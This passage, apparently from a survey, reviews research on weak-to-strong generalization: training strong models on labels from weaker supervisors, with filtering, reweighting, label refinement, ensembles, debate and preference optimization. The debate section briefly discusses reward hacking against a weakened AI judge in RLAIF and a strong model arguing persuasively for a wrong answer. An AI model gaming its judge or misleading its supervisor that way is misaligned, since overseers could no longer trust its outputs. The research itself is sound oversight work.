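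Filtering also narrows the training set, because a supervisor is most confident on easy examples. If the supervisor that misreads praise phrased as a negation has low confidence on such reviews, the filter removes all of them, and the student must generalize to them from plain reviews alone. This can work, as Lang and colleagues showed for reviews their supervisor left unlabelled. But if the supervisor misreads them with high confidence, the filter keeps the wrong labels and may remove correct ones instead.

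### Training only on easy examples

To isolate the effect of a narrow training set, Burns and colleagues trained models on easy examples with correct labels. They used chess puzzles with Elo ratings based on how often people solve them. They fine-tuned models only on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied between 800 and 1300, and then tested them on puzzles of every difficulty. Even with the lowest cutoff, the models solved more puzzles on average than they did without fine-tuning, and the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than before, or slightly worse. This failure isn't visible in the average, yet these hard puzzles matter most if a supervisor can label only easy examples.

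For the language tasks, the researchers defined an example's difficulty by the smallest model that got it right, provided all larger models did too. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder examples into the training set, with every label correct and the number of examples held constant. Large models trained on easy examples still often performed well. The researchers also had GPT-4 rank the examples by difficulty, and in preliminary tests, training on the easiest 30% or 50% worked very well. However, GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, even when the extra context made them easy for small models. If the "easy" set contained some hard examples, the result overstates how well training on easy examples works.

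Two later studies reported more encouraging results. Hase and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained reward models on easier mathematics problems and used them to judge solutions to harder ones. These results may differ from those in chess because the models had already learned much of what the hard questions require during pretraining, so fine-tuning only had to show them the task.

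### Choosing examples that connect easy and hard patterns

A supervisor's most confident labels include many examples that teach the student nothing beyond what the supervisor knows. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, look instead for overlap examples, which combine easy and hard patterns. Nobody marks these in advance, so the researchers find them in two steps:

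1. They set aside the examples on which the supervisor has low confidence, on the assumption that these contain only hard patterns. An algorithm places the cutoff where the confidence scores change most clearly.
2. They compare each remaining example with the ones set aside, using the inner product of their feature vectors. A remaining example that closely resembles at least one of them probably contains a hard pattern too, and so counts as an overlap example.

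The review "A wonderful film with never a dull moment" would pass both steps, because the supervisor is confident about it and it resembles reviews the supervisor is unsure about. A plain "wonderful film" would fail the second step. The method first filters by confidence, then favours the remaining examples that are closest to those it removed. If the supervisor is confidently wrong about hard examples, its wrong labels pass the first step, as they would pass any confidence filter.

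The same test can guide the collection of new data from several sources. Shin and colleagues sample each source once, then repeatedly choose the source with the highest value of

share of overlap examples found so far + √(2 ln *T* / *n*),

where *T* is the total number of rounds and *n* the number of times they have tried that source. With *T* = 100, a source with a 30% share after 40 tries scores 0.78, while one with 20% after 10 tries scores 1.16 and gets the next turn. The second term keeps a source from losing out because of a few unlucky samples.

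In a synthetic test, a student trained with very few overlap examples struggled to learn the hard pattern and could get worse on easy examples. As the share of overlap examples grew, the student's accuracy rose steeply and approached that of a student trained on correct labels. The researchers also report that choosing sources this way made better use of the data on several real datasets.

The choice of examples matters even more when the data covers several skills. If a supervisor is good at arithmetic and poor at geometry, a single confidence cutoff could remove nearly all the geometry. Applying the cutoff separately to each skill, as Burns and colleagues did for each class, would keep both skills in the training set but would also let in less accurate geometry labels.

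### Giving doubtful labels less weight

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a number that reflects how much the trainer trusts the label. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* proposes getting several answers from the supervisor to each question, estimating how reliable they are, and using that estimate to filter or reweight the data.

Soft labels already have an effect similar to weighting examples by the supervisor's confidence. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability *w* of 0.9, and the student gives it 0.5. The ordinary loss pushes the student's logit up by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A hard "yes" with a weight of 2*w* − 1 = 0.8 pushes it up by 0.8 × (1 − 0.5), which is also 0.4. When the student is at 0.5, the two are equal for any *w*. They differ later in training, because the soft label stops raising the logit when the student reaches 0.9,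 while the weighted hard label keeps pushing the student's probability towards 1. Adding confidence weights to soft labels therefore discounts examples twice for the supervisor's uncertainty.

Giving examples a small weight instead of dropping them keeps some of the hard cases in the student's training data. Trainers can also raise the weights of rare kinds of examples to make up for a narrow dataset, but this only works if the dataset contains some of them. Lang and colleagues point out that it can't help when the labelled and unlabelled examples don't overlap at all.

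### Having the student correct the labels

In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) treat a strong model as a mixture of many ways of answering, such as different personas. The weak labels show which one the trainer wants, but they contain factual mistakes. In one example, they train GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate using answers from Falcon 7B, a smaller model. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answers in pirate style but wrongly names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

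Fine-tuning on such answers mixes a supervisor with the wrong facts and a student with the wrong style. Let *A* be the supervisor's squared error, *B* that of the strong model before fine-tuning, and η the strength with which training holds the student to its original state. In a linear version of the problem, the researchers prove that

student's expected error ≥ (*A* + η²*B*) / (1 + η)²,

plus a further term that is never negative. If *A* is 0.4 and *B* is 0.5, the limit is 0.4 for η = 0 and 0.225 for η = 1, and no value of η brings it below 0.22. The student can beat its supervisor, but no number of labels will make it fully accurate. This assumes that the student is able to express the supervisor's mistakes, which the more optimistic linear theory of Charikar and colleagues allows it not to be.

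Their alternative is label refinement. They put a few weakly labelled examples into the strong model's prompt, without fine-tuning it, and have it write new answers to the remaining questions. They then train on these answers. With Falcon's answers as examples, GPT-3.5 kept the pirate style and correctly named Paul Newman. By contrast, a GPT-3.5 fine-tuned directly on Falcon's answers failed to find rhymes for "instruct", though the original model found them easily.

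In this theory, the examples in the prompt are evidence of which persona the trainer wants. Suppose the model starts with a 5% probability for the pirate, and each example is five times as likely to come from a pirate as from anyone else. The probability rises to 87% after three examples and over 99% after five. At 87%, 13% of the new labels would still come from the wrong persona.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove that under their assumptions such a bias generally remains, because the strong model doesn't know exactly how the weak labels are flawed. When it remains, neither refinement nor direct training on the weak labels reaches the right answer, even with unlimited data. They also describe an idealized procedure that does reach it, which separates the strong model's different ways of answering, works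 out from the weak labels which one the trainer wants, and uses only the strong model's version of it.

They tested all three on a persona task with GPT-4o-mini as the student. Direct training made its answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona. The idealized procedure preserved accuracy and fully transferred the persona. To implement this procedure, they sorted the strong model's answers into clusters and trained on the cluster most similar to the weak labels. This suits personas, which differ visibly in style, but right and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem may look alike. The researchers say the procedure may not be practical for such tasks.

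Another option is to clean the supervisor's text before training the student on it. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) does this by comparing the weak model before and after its alignment training, and generating text that favours what the training made more likely. The paper reports consistent improvements across model families.

### Replacing labels where the student knows better

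If the strong model already knows an answer, a weak label for it can only do harm. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* therefore uses weak labels only for questions the student probably can't answer, in four steps:

1. The strong model answers questions from ARC, a set of science questions with known answers. The researchers mark each question by whether the model got it right.
2. They train the strong model to predict these marks. Its output is called P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer.
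3. On the new task, questions with a P(IK) above 0.8 get the student's own answer as their label. The others keep the weak label.
4. Graph smoothing then adjusts each remaining weak label towards the labels of similar questions in the same batch. The new label is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times a weighted average of the batch, in which similar questions count most.

The last step, smoothing, makes only small corrections. A weak label of 0.3 whose neighbours average 0.9 moves to 0.36. Smoothing can reverse a label only if the label started between about 0.44 and 0.56.

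The table shows the Qwen-14B student's accuracy in per cent, with the best of the five alternative losses in each row for comparison.

| Supervisor and task | Naive | Best alternative loss | Selective | PGR of selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 65% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 65.9 | 66.3 | 68.6 | 15% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 72.0 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 88.1 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 71% |
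| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 80.9 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 81.4 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 45% |

The selective method scores highest in every row, beating naive fine-tuning by about three points on average and the best alternative loss by about one. But it uses correct labels from ARC, which the other methods don't get. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, a version that trained the P(IK) classifier alongside the student but didn't use it to choose labels gained 1.5 of the full method's 2.5 points over naive fine-tuning. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the additional training on ARC.

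The method also depends on P(IK) predicting which questions the student can answer on tasks for which nobody has correct labels. The researchers tested this by training a classifier on one task and measuring its AUC on others. A classifier trained on ARC scored 89% on SciQ and about 80% on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but only 64% on Winogrande, a harder test of common sense. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, the hardest task, it scored 48%, no better than chance (50%), while a classifier trained on GSM8K itself reached 69%.

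### Doing without a supervisor

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, drop the weak labels altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the pretrained model. The score of a set is

α × Σ ln P(label of an example | all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

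The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that they all follow one concept. The second penalizes logical conflicts, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct. Without this penalty, the search can end up giving every example the same label, which makes the labels perfectly predictable. This happened almost every time on the Alpaca dataset, where the task is to choose the better of two replies.

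The search typically starts with eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, resolves any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score goes up. Sometimes it also keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck early. The chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 points is 61% at the starting "temperature" of 10, but under 1% once the temperature has fallen to 1.

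Llama models fine-tuned on the resulting labels scored 77.0% at judging GSM8K solutions and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With correct labels they scored 78.1% and 92.0%. On Alpaca, ICM scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on human annotators' labels. The researchers also tested how well the model could guess which of two blog posts a man had written. People scored about 60%, while ICM scored 80%, about the same as training on correct labels. This is one of the few tests in which the model was actually better than the humans who might have supervised it.

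ICM can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. To demonstrate this, Wen, Ankner and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model had to judge which of two poems was better without being told about this preference, and ICM did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, which is that such methods succeed when the pretrained model's expectations are already close to the process that produced the data.

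Weak labels could have helped here. Even if a fifth of them were wrong at random, a few hundred would be enough to show that the preferred poems mention the sun. Without them, a trainer needs another way to convey an unusual preference and to find out whether the model has learned a different one. Wen, Ankner and colleagues therefore expect people to keep writing the principles a model should follow and checking that the model interprets them as intended.

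## Using several supervisors, together or in a chain

A trainer can add more supervisors instead of repairing one supervisor's labels. The supervisors can form a chain, in which each model trains the next larger one, or they can all label the same questions.

### A chain of growing models

Researchers call the chain bootstrapping. They hope people could align a model slightly more capable than themselves, use it to align a still more capable one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles, with two models between the supervisor and the final student. The supervisor labelled 50,000 puzzles for the smaller of the two. That model then labelled 50,000 new puzzles for the larger one, which labelled another 50,000 for the student. As in the basic experiment, no model labelled puzzles it had trained on.

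With the chain, accuracy kept rising with the size of the student instead of flattening out as it had under direct supervision, and the largest students benefited most. But in preliminary experiments, the chain improved results only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. It also requires two extra fine-tuning runs and three times as many unlabelled puzzles.

Whether a chain helps depends on how much of the gap each small step recovers compared with a direct jump. In an invented example, a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and three larger models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If the largest model learns directly from the supervisor and recovers only 17% of the gap, it reaches 30%. If the models learn in a chain and each step recovers 40% of its gap, they reach 28%, 41% and 56%. But if a direct jump recovers 50% and each small step only 30%, the largest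 model reaches 50% directly and 49% through the chain, so the extra steps don't help. Burns and colleagues explain their results this way, since PGR had fallen with wider gaps only on chess.

The arithmetic overstates the benefit of chains, though. If every step recovered 10% of its own gap, whatever the size of that gap, the chain would still recover 19% of the whole gap, because each student would have a better supervisor than the one before. PGR on reward modelling was usually about 10%, yet the chain didn't help there. The calculation assumes that a model trained on weak labels supervises as well as an equally accurate model trained on correct labels. That is doubtful, because any mistakes an intermediate model has copied are ones a pretrained model can learn, so the next student can probably learn them too.

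Mistakes can also build up along the chain. If the intermediate model learns to misread praise phrased as a negation, it gives the next student the same wrong labels, along with new mistakes of its own. In Yao and colleagues' theory of pretraining, improvement stops at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias. A chain can improve on that level only if each intermediate model is less biased than the model that trained it.

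### When a vote helps

Suppose three supervisors answer yes-or-no questions, each with 70% accuracy, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of the questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With five such supervisors, it is right 83.7% of the time. But if the three supervisors make identical errors, the vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single supervisor.

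Other patterns of error give results outside this range. If no two supervisors are ever wrong on the same question, the vote is always right. If they are always wrong in pairs, and each pair is wrong together on 15% of the questions, the vote is right only 55% of the time. Voting can also hurt when some supervisors are more accurate than others. With independent errors and accuracies of 80%, 60% and 60%, the vote is right 74.4% of the time, so the trainer would do better to use the best supervisor alone.

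A student can average out independent random errors by itself, given enough labels, so a vote is more useful against systematic errors that differ between supervisors. If one supervisor mislabels negated praise, another mislabels irony and a third mislabels long reviews, then on most reviews two of them can outvote the one that is wrong.

Trainers can check for shared errors without correct labels if they know roughly how accurate the supervisors are. Two supervisors with 70% accuracy and independent errors agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of yes-or-no questions. Agreement well above that means they tend to be wrong on the same questions.

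### Bayesian combination

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* combines five small models from different families, with accuracies between 68.5% and 73.1% on SciQ's science questions. Any two of them agreed on about 75% of the test questions, which the researchers take as a sign that the models complement each other well. If their errors were independent, the models would agree on only about 59%. For a typical pair, 75% agreement means that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong about 57% of the time, compared with 29% for independent errors. The models' errors differ enough to leave something to exploit, but much less than in the example of the vote.

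The paper's simplest method averages the student's losses against the five labels. With cross-entropy loss, this is the same as training on the average of the supervisors' probabilities. Another method, FlyingSquid, uses the pattern of agreement among the supervisors to estimate how reliable each one is.

In the Bayesian method, the student gives each class *k* a positive number *a*<sub>k</sub>, which measures the evidence for that class. Its probability for the class is *a*<sub>k</sub> divided by the sum of all these numbers. A student with 8 for "yes" and 2 for "no" gives the same probability as one with 80 and 20, but claims less evidence. The main part of the loss is

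ln(sum of all *a*) − ln *a*<sub>k</sub>,

where *k* is the labelled class. This is just the ordinary cross-entropy. What distinguishes the method is an added penalty on evidence for classes that a label contradicts. When the supervisors disagree, the penalty applies to both answers, so the student should claim little evidence for either.

The student was Qwen-7B, with a ceiling of 89.8%. The table shows its accuracy in per cent, with and without the confidence loss.

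| Source of labels | Without confidence loss | With confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best single supervisor for the student | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| Five supervisors, averaged | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| Five supervisors, FlyingSquid | 83.2 | 85.5 |
| Five supervisors, Bayesian | 83.1 | 86.6 |

Without the confidence loss, five supervisors were no better than the best one. With it, the Bayesian method gained 2.3 points over the best single supervisor. Most of this gain therefore seems to come from how the student trains, since better labels alone should have helped with or without the loss. On CosmosQA, the Bayesian student reached 76.0% with three supervisors, compared with 73.1% for the best student trained by a single supervisor, and again the gain nearly vanished without the confidence loss. Using five supervisors also requires training five small models and having each of them label every question.

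The paper also tests the methods on slot filling, where a model extracts details such as times and names from a spoken request. In one method, called joint decoding, the supervisors propose answers, score all the proposals together and pass the winner to the student. With four supervisors, the student scored 0.711. Adding TinyLlama as the fifth lowered the score to 0.671, below the best supervisor's own 0.680. When TinyLlama could propose answers but not score them, the student scored 0.706. The researchers attribute the drop to TinyLlama's poor performance, yet its own score, 0.676, was the second highest of the five. A supervisor can evidently be good at answering questions but bad at judging other models' answers, so its accuracy isn't enough to decide how much weight its scores should get.

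### Boosting

Boosting trains new supervisors to make up for the failures of earlier ones. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) adapt AdaBoost, a classic boosting method, to language models that write out their answers. They fine-tune a small model on correct labels and find which tokens (pieces of text) it gets wrong in the answers. They give these tokens more weight, train a fresh copy of the model on a sample that favours them, and repeat this for up to five rounds.

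To label a new question, the models write an answer together, one token at a time, by adding up their probabilities for the next token. Each model's vote has the weight

ln((1 − *e*)/*e*) + ln(*e*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *e*<sub>0</sub>)),

where *e* is its weighted error rate in training and *e*<sub>0</sub> the error rate of the original model before fine-tuning. A model that is no better than the original gets a weight of zero. If fine-tuning reduces the error rate from 60% to 30%, the weight is 0.85 + 0.41, or about 1.25.

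The weights matter. When Agrawal and colleagues gave five 3-billion-parameter models equal votes, accuracy on Quartz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another, fell from 81.3% to 76.0%. This is probably because the later models concentrate on hard cases and may be worse overall.

The main experiments used copies of Qwen2.5-3B as supervisors and Qwen2.5-7B as the student. The table gives percentage accuracy on ARC's science questions, Quartz, and a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems.

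| Task | Single supervisor | Its student | Ensemble | Its student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 54.0 | 56.7 | 57.0 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Quartz | 81.3 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| Mathematics | 61.7 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 65.9 |

The ensemble was 2.3 to 4.0 points more accurate than the single supervisor, and students trained on its labels were 2.0 to 3.2 points more accurate than the single supervisor's students. But the students' lead over their own supervisors shrank on every task, for example from 2.7 to 1.7 points on ARC. The improvement came from better supervision, and the students kept most of it without adding to it. PGR measured against each student's own supervisor still rises from 51% to 71% on ARC, because the ensemble leaves a smaller gap to recover, so PGR alone would suggest that the students added more.

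These students also trained on the supervisor's correctly labelled half of the data. The same 7-billion-parameter model trained only on that half scored 56.0%, 83.5% and 62.9%. Labels from a single supervisor added at most 1.5 points, and nothing in mathematics, while labels from the ensemble added 2.1 to 4.6 points.

The paper's experiments with Pythia models, in which students trained only on weak labels from Quartz, suggest the opposite. For the six pairs whose supervisors had at least 410 million parameters, boosting raised the supervisors' accuracy on the student's training questions by an average of only 0.1 points, but the students improved by 1.8 points. Perhaps the ensemble's mistakes were harder to imitate. Each figure is an average of only three runs, with standard errors often between half a point and a point, so the effect needs confirmation.

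More accurate supervisors don't always produce better students either. When Agrawal and colleagues trained supervisors on easy SciQ questions and students on hard ones, boosting made the supervisors more accurate but didn't help some of the students. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) also uses AdaBoost, along with gradient boosting, in which each new model corrects the remaining error of the ones before it. Agrawal and colleagues describe that paper's gains as limited.

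Boosting needs no additional training labels and doesn't increase the computation needed to train or run the student. But the supervisors have to train one after another, so five rounds take about five times as long as one, and labelling requires five times as much computation.

### Specialists

A vote fails when only one supervisor knows the answer. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, therefore send each example to a single specialist. Nobody knows in advance which specialist is right for an unlabelled example, so they let the student choose:

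1. The student trains on labels from a generalist supervisor.
2. For each example, the researchers pick the specialist whose output is closest to the student's current prediction.
3. They discard labels on which specialist and student disagree too strongly. In the experiments, the test was whether their top three classes matched.
4. The student trains on the remaining labels, and the process repeats with narrower specialists.

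The specialist's label can still differ from the student's guess. A student might recognize that a picture shows a dog but misidentify the breed, and a dog specialist could correct the error.

Liu and Alahi tested this on ImageNet with AlexNet supervisors and a student built on DINOv2, a much stronger image model. They divided the 1,000 classes among two, then four, then eight specialists. When they used the correct labels to pick the specialist, each doubling raised the accuracy of the supervision by more than 5 points. When the student picked the specialist, the gain was about two thirds as large. With eight specialists and the filter, PGR was more than 15% higher (presumably in percentage points) than with the generalist alone. On DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles such as sketches and paintings, six specialists raised PGR by 17% with hard labels and 14% with soft ones.

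Part of the improvement in the labels comes from the student. Choosing the right one of eight specialists narrows 1,000 possible classes to 125, and even a generalist would do better if its choices were narrowed this way. The method thus feeds the student's knowledge back into its labels, much as the confidence loss does. When the student chooses the wrong specialist, that specialist can't give the right label because the correct class isn't among its 125. The filter may catch some of these cases, but not those where the student and specialist favour the same wrong classes.

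The method needs modest compute in these experiments, where training a specialist means training one linear layer. With full language models, it would require training and running a team of supervisors and retraining the student at every level. Liu and Alahi tested the method only on images and leave open whether it works for language.

### Debate

Debate uses strong models to help a weak supervisor label more accurately. Two strong models argue for opposite answers, and the supervisor chooses a label after reading the arguments. The student then trains on these labels. This should work if the supervisor finds it easier to recognize a flaw once an opponent points it out than to solve the problem alone. It could fail if a strong model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

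*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests how much rounds of debate help a weak judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces the human rater. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Its verdicts stayed more reliable during training when an opponent replied to the first model, and more reliable still when the first model could answer back. The trained model's accuracy on validation problems also rose with each added turn. In preliminary experiments with a normal judge, the researchers saw no benefit from letting the first model answer back.

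This supports the use of debate where supervisors are weakest, although after two turns the weakened judge was still much less reliable than the normal one. The weakened judge also differed from a typical weak supervisor, because it had lost its room to reason rather than its knowledge. The experiment trained a model by reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much a student would gain from fine-tuning on labels produced by debate.

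Debate also requires strong models to write arguments for every question and the supervisor to read them. Since these arguments draw on knowledge already in the strong models, a fair test would compare the student with the same strong model given a good prompt, and with a student whose supervisor labelled the questions without a debate.

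## Training reward models and preferences on weak labels

Better labels would help most in reward modelling, because the student's scores determine what an assistant learns to do. One systematic mistake in those scores can affect thousands of the assistant's responses. Reward modelling was also the task on which weak-to-strong training did worst in 2023, when naive fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap. Researchers have tried both to improve the reward model and to do without one by training an assistant directly on a small model's preferences.

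### From two scores to a weak label

The weak label for a pair of responses is a probability computed from the difference between the supervisor's two scores. For example, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give the first response a 69% probability of being better. If the student's scores are 3 points apart, which corresponds to 95%, training pulls them closer, even if one response really is much better.

Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same label as scores of 1.2 and 0.4, since only the difference counts. The label therefore doesn't indicate whether either response is acceptable. A reward model can learn to rank two bad responses correctly without any signal that both are bad.

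### Training on the responses first

The best reward-modelling results in the 2023 paper came from adding a step called generative fine-tuning. Before using any weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained the strong model to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate responses, as in pretraining, regardless of how people had ranked the responses. They did this to make the differences between responses more prominent in the model's internal features. Earlier research had similarly found that learning to predict the text of online reviews led a model to represent sentiment prominently.

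This extra training raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Combined with early stopping based on the correct labels, it raised PGR to 30–40%, which would make reward modelling competitive with the other tasks. But an overseer without correct labels could only count on the gain of 10 to 20 points.

Even that gain may be somewhat inflated. People or stronger models wrote some of the responses, so the student could learn from text that was better than anything its supervisor could produce, even though the step treats all responses alike and doesn't reveal which ones people preferred. Someone overseeing a superhuman model might have no such text. Burns and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with responses only from weaker models.

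### How a change in probability acts as a reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains an assistant on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the model's starting point. The result can nevertheless serve as a reward model. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, its reward is

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln[π<sub>after</sub>(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>before</sub>(*y* | *x*)],

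where π<sub>before</sub> and π<sub>after</sub> are the probabilities of the response before and after preference training, and β is a positive constant. The logarithm is called the log-probability ratio.

Suppose preference training raises the probability of one response from 1 to 3 in a million and lowers that of another from 8 to 4 in a million. The logs of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.10 and −0.69, so the first response has the higher reward, although the second is still more probable. Dividing by the original probability removes whatever already made a response likely, such as being short or using common phrases, and leaves the effect of the preference training.

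Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, take the justification from the work that introduced DPO. RLHF looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus β times its KL divergence from the original model. The solution is

π<sub>after</sub>(*y* | *x*) = π<sub>before</sub>(*y* | *x*) e<sup>*r*(*x*, *y*)/β</sup> / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for *r* gives the log-probability ratio times β, plus β ln *Z*(*x*). This last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out when we compare two of them. The equation holds exactly only for a perfectly trained model. With a real one, the ratio gives an estimate of the reward.

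### A small model as preference labeller

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used this ratio to replace human labellers. They trained OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model, on part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each remaining pair, they labelled the response with the higher ratio as preferred. They then trained larger models with DPO, once on these weak labels and once on the human labels for the same pairs.

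Tao and Li scored the resulting assistants' responses with a large separate reward model, the "gold" model. Students from OPT-1.3B to OPT-13B scored about as well with weak labels as with human labels, or better. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B all scored higher with weak labels, as did the OPT students on a summarization task. GPT-4 compared responses from the two versions of five of the students on 100 prompts and preferred the weakly trained version about half the time. With so few prompts, a true preference rate of 45% or 55% would be hard to distinguish from an even split.

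The surprising part is that the weak labels matched the human ones on only 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li trained OPT-1.3B on the matching and the mismatching pairs separately:

| Training pairs | Labels matching human choice | Average gold score | Gain over the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weak labels | 60.6% | 4.84 | 2.61 |
| Matching pairs only | 100% | 4.78 | 2.56 |
| Mismatching pairs only | 0% | 4.01 | 1.79 |

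Tao and Li argue that human labels are unreliable too. When the weak and human labels disagreed, the gold model's preference matched the weak label 44.3% of the time, and the two responses were usually close in quality. When GPT-4 judged the same pair ten times, its majority answer got 66% of the votes on pairs where the labels disagreed, compared with 84% where they agreed. If we trust the gold model, the human labels were right only about 4.5 percentage points more often overall than the weak ones. The small model may have averaged out some of the human labellers' random errors.

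But the table also suggests that the test isn't very sensitive to the labels. Training only on labels that contradicted people's preferences still produced about two thirds of the full gain. Before DPO, every student had learned to imitate the responses labelled as preferred, and this alone may account for much of the improvement over a model without fine-tuning. An insensitive test would also explain why labels from OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4 led to similar results.

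Tao and Li say their findings challenge the poor reward-modelling results of Burns and colleagues, because accuracy on noisy human preferences is a questionable measure. But random errors in the test labels can't explain a low PGR. If a fraction *e* of the test labels is wrong at random, every difference in accuracy shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2*e*, which cancels out of the ratio. Systematic human errors could lower PGR, because a ceiling model trained on human labels would learn them and get credit for them on the test. The two studies also measure different things, since a reward model can predict human choices poorly and still be good enough for one round of DPO.

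### Supervisors and a student that train each other

Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MACPO*, let the supervisors improve along with the student. MACPO stands for multi-agent contrastive preference optimization. Its supervisors were Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, and the student was Llama2-70B. The supervisors write whole answers instead of choosing between two:

1. The supervisors learn from good answers in the dataset, then answer new questions. The student trains on their answers.
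2. For each question, the student's preferred example is the supervisor's answer that the student itself finds most probable. The supervisors' preferred example is the student's answer.
3. The researchers train a separate copy of each model to give bad answers. Each model's rejected example comes from its own bad copy.
4. All the models except the bad copies train on these pairs with DPO and an added imitation loss. The process then repeats from step 2 with new answers.

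MACPO is meant to teach each model good behaviour it wouldn't have produced itself, and to train out the bad behaviour it is most likely to produce. A reward model from outside the experiment scored the students' answers on two subsets of HH-RLHF and on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Students trained with naive fine-tuning averaged 49.4, and those trained with the confidence loss averaged 49.1. MACPO students averaged 59.5 after one round, 67.4 after two and 67.9 after three. Human judges preferred the MACPO student's answers to the confidence-loss student's in 69% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, and preferred the confidence-loss student's in at most 14%.

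The first round probably beat naive fine-tuning because it used rejected examples, which naive fine-tuning doesn't. Self-rewarding, in which the model builds preference pairs by rating its own answers, reached 56.6 without weak supervisors. The later rounds did depend on the supervisors. With only one supervisor, the student began to get worse after the second round, and freezing the supervisors after their initial training also lowered the scores.

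By then, however, the supervisors were no longer weak in the original sense. They had learned from a 70-billion-parameter model and outscored the students trained with the other methods. The gains show that models of different sizes can usefully train each other, but they are less informative about human supervisors, who can't be fine-tuned on the student's answers.

### Passing on a small model's change

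In weak-to-strong preference optimization (WSPO), the small model provides neither labels nor answers. Zhu and colleagues train it on preferences, measure how this changes the probability of each response, and teach the strong model to make a similar change. For each response, the loss is

(γ × student's log-probability ratio − small model's log-probability ratio)² / length of the response.

The setting γ controls the size of the change. If preference training made a response three times as probable for the small model, the student's target is also a threefold increase at γ = 1, but a ninefold increase at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.1, which worked well in a dialogue experiment, the target is an increase of 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000 times. This is possible because any particular long response has a tiny probability. The method needs only one response per prompt, and it can use even rejected responses.

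In the main experiments, Qwen2-1.5B was trained on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and Qwen2-7B learned from the change this training made in the smaller model. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure the percentage of cases in which a judge prefers the model's answers to reference answers, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Qwen2-7B version | Benchmark | Before | DPO | WSPO |
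|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, fine-tuned on dialogues | AlpacaEval 2 | 11.5 | 14.1 | 26.8 |
| | Arena-Hard | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |
| | MT-Bench | 5.86 | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| Instruct (already trained as an assistant) | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.7 | 32.1 | 47.0 |
| | Arena-Hard | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |
| | MT-Bench | 7.19 | 7.26 | 7.33 |

The small Instruct model had improved by only 1.6 points on Arena-Hard, from 2.4 to 4.0, while the large one gained 9.9. Even when the change came from a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the large model reached 45.0. Its average on five tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 65.5 to 66.6, so it doesn't seem to have lost skills.

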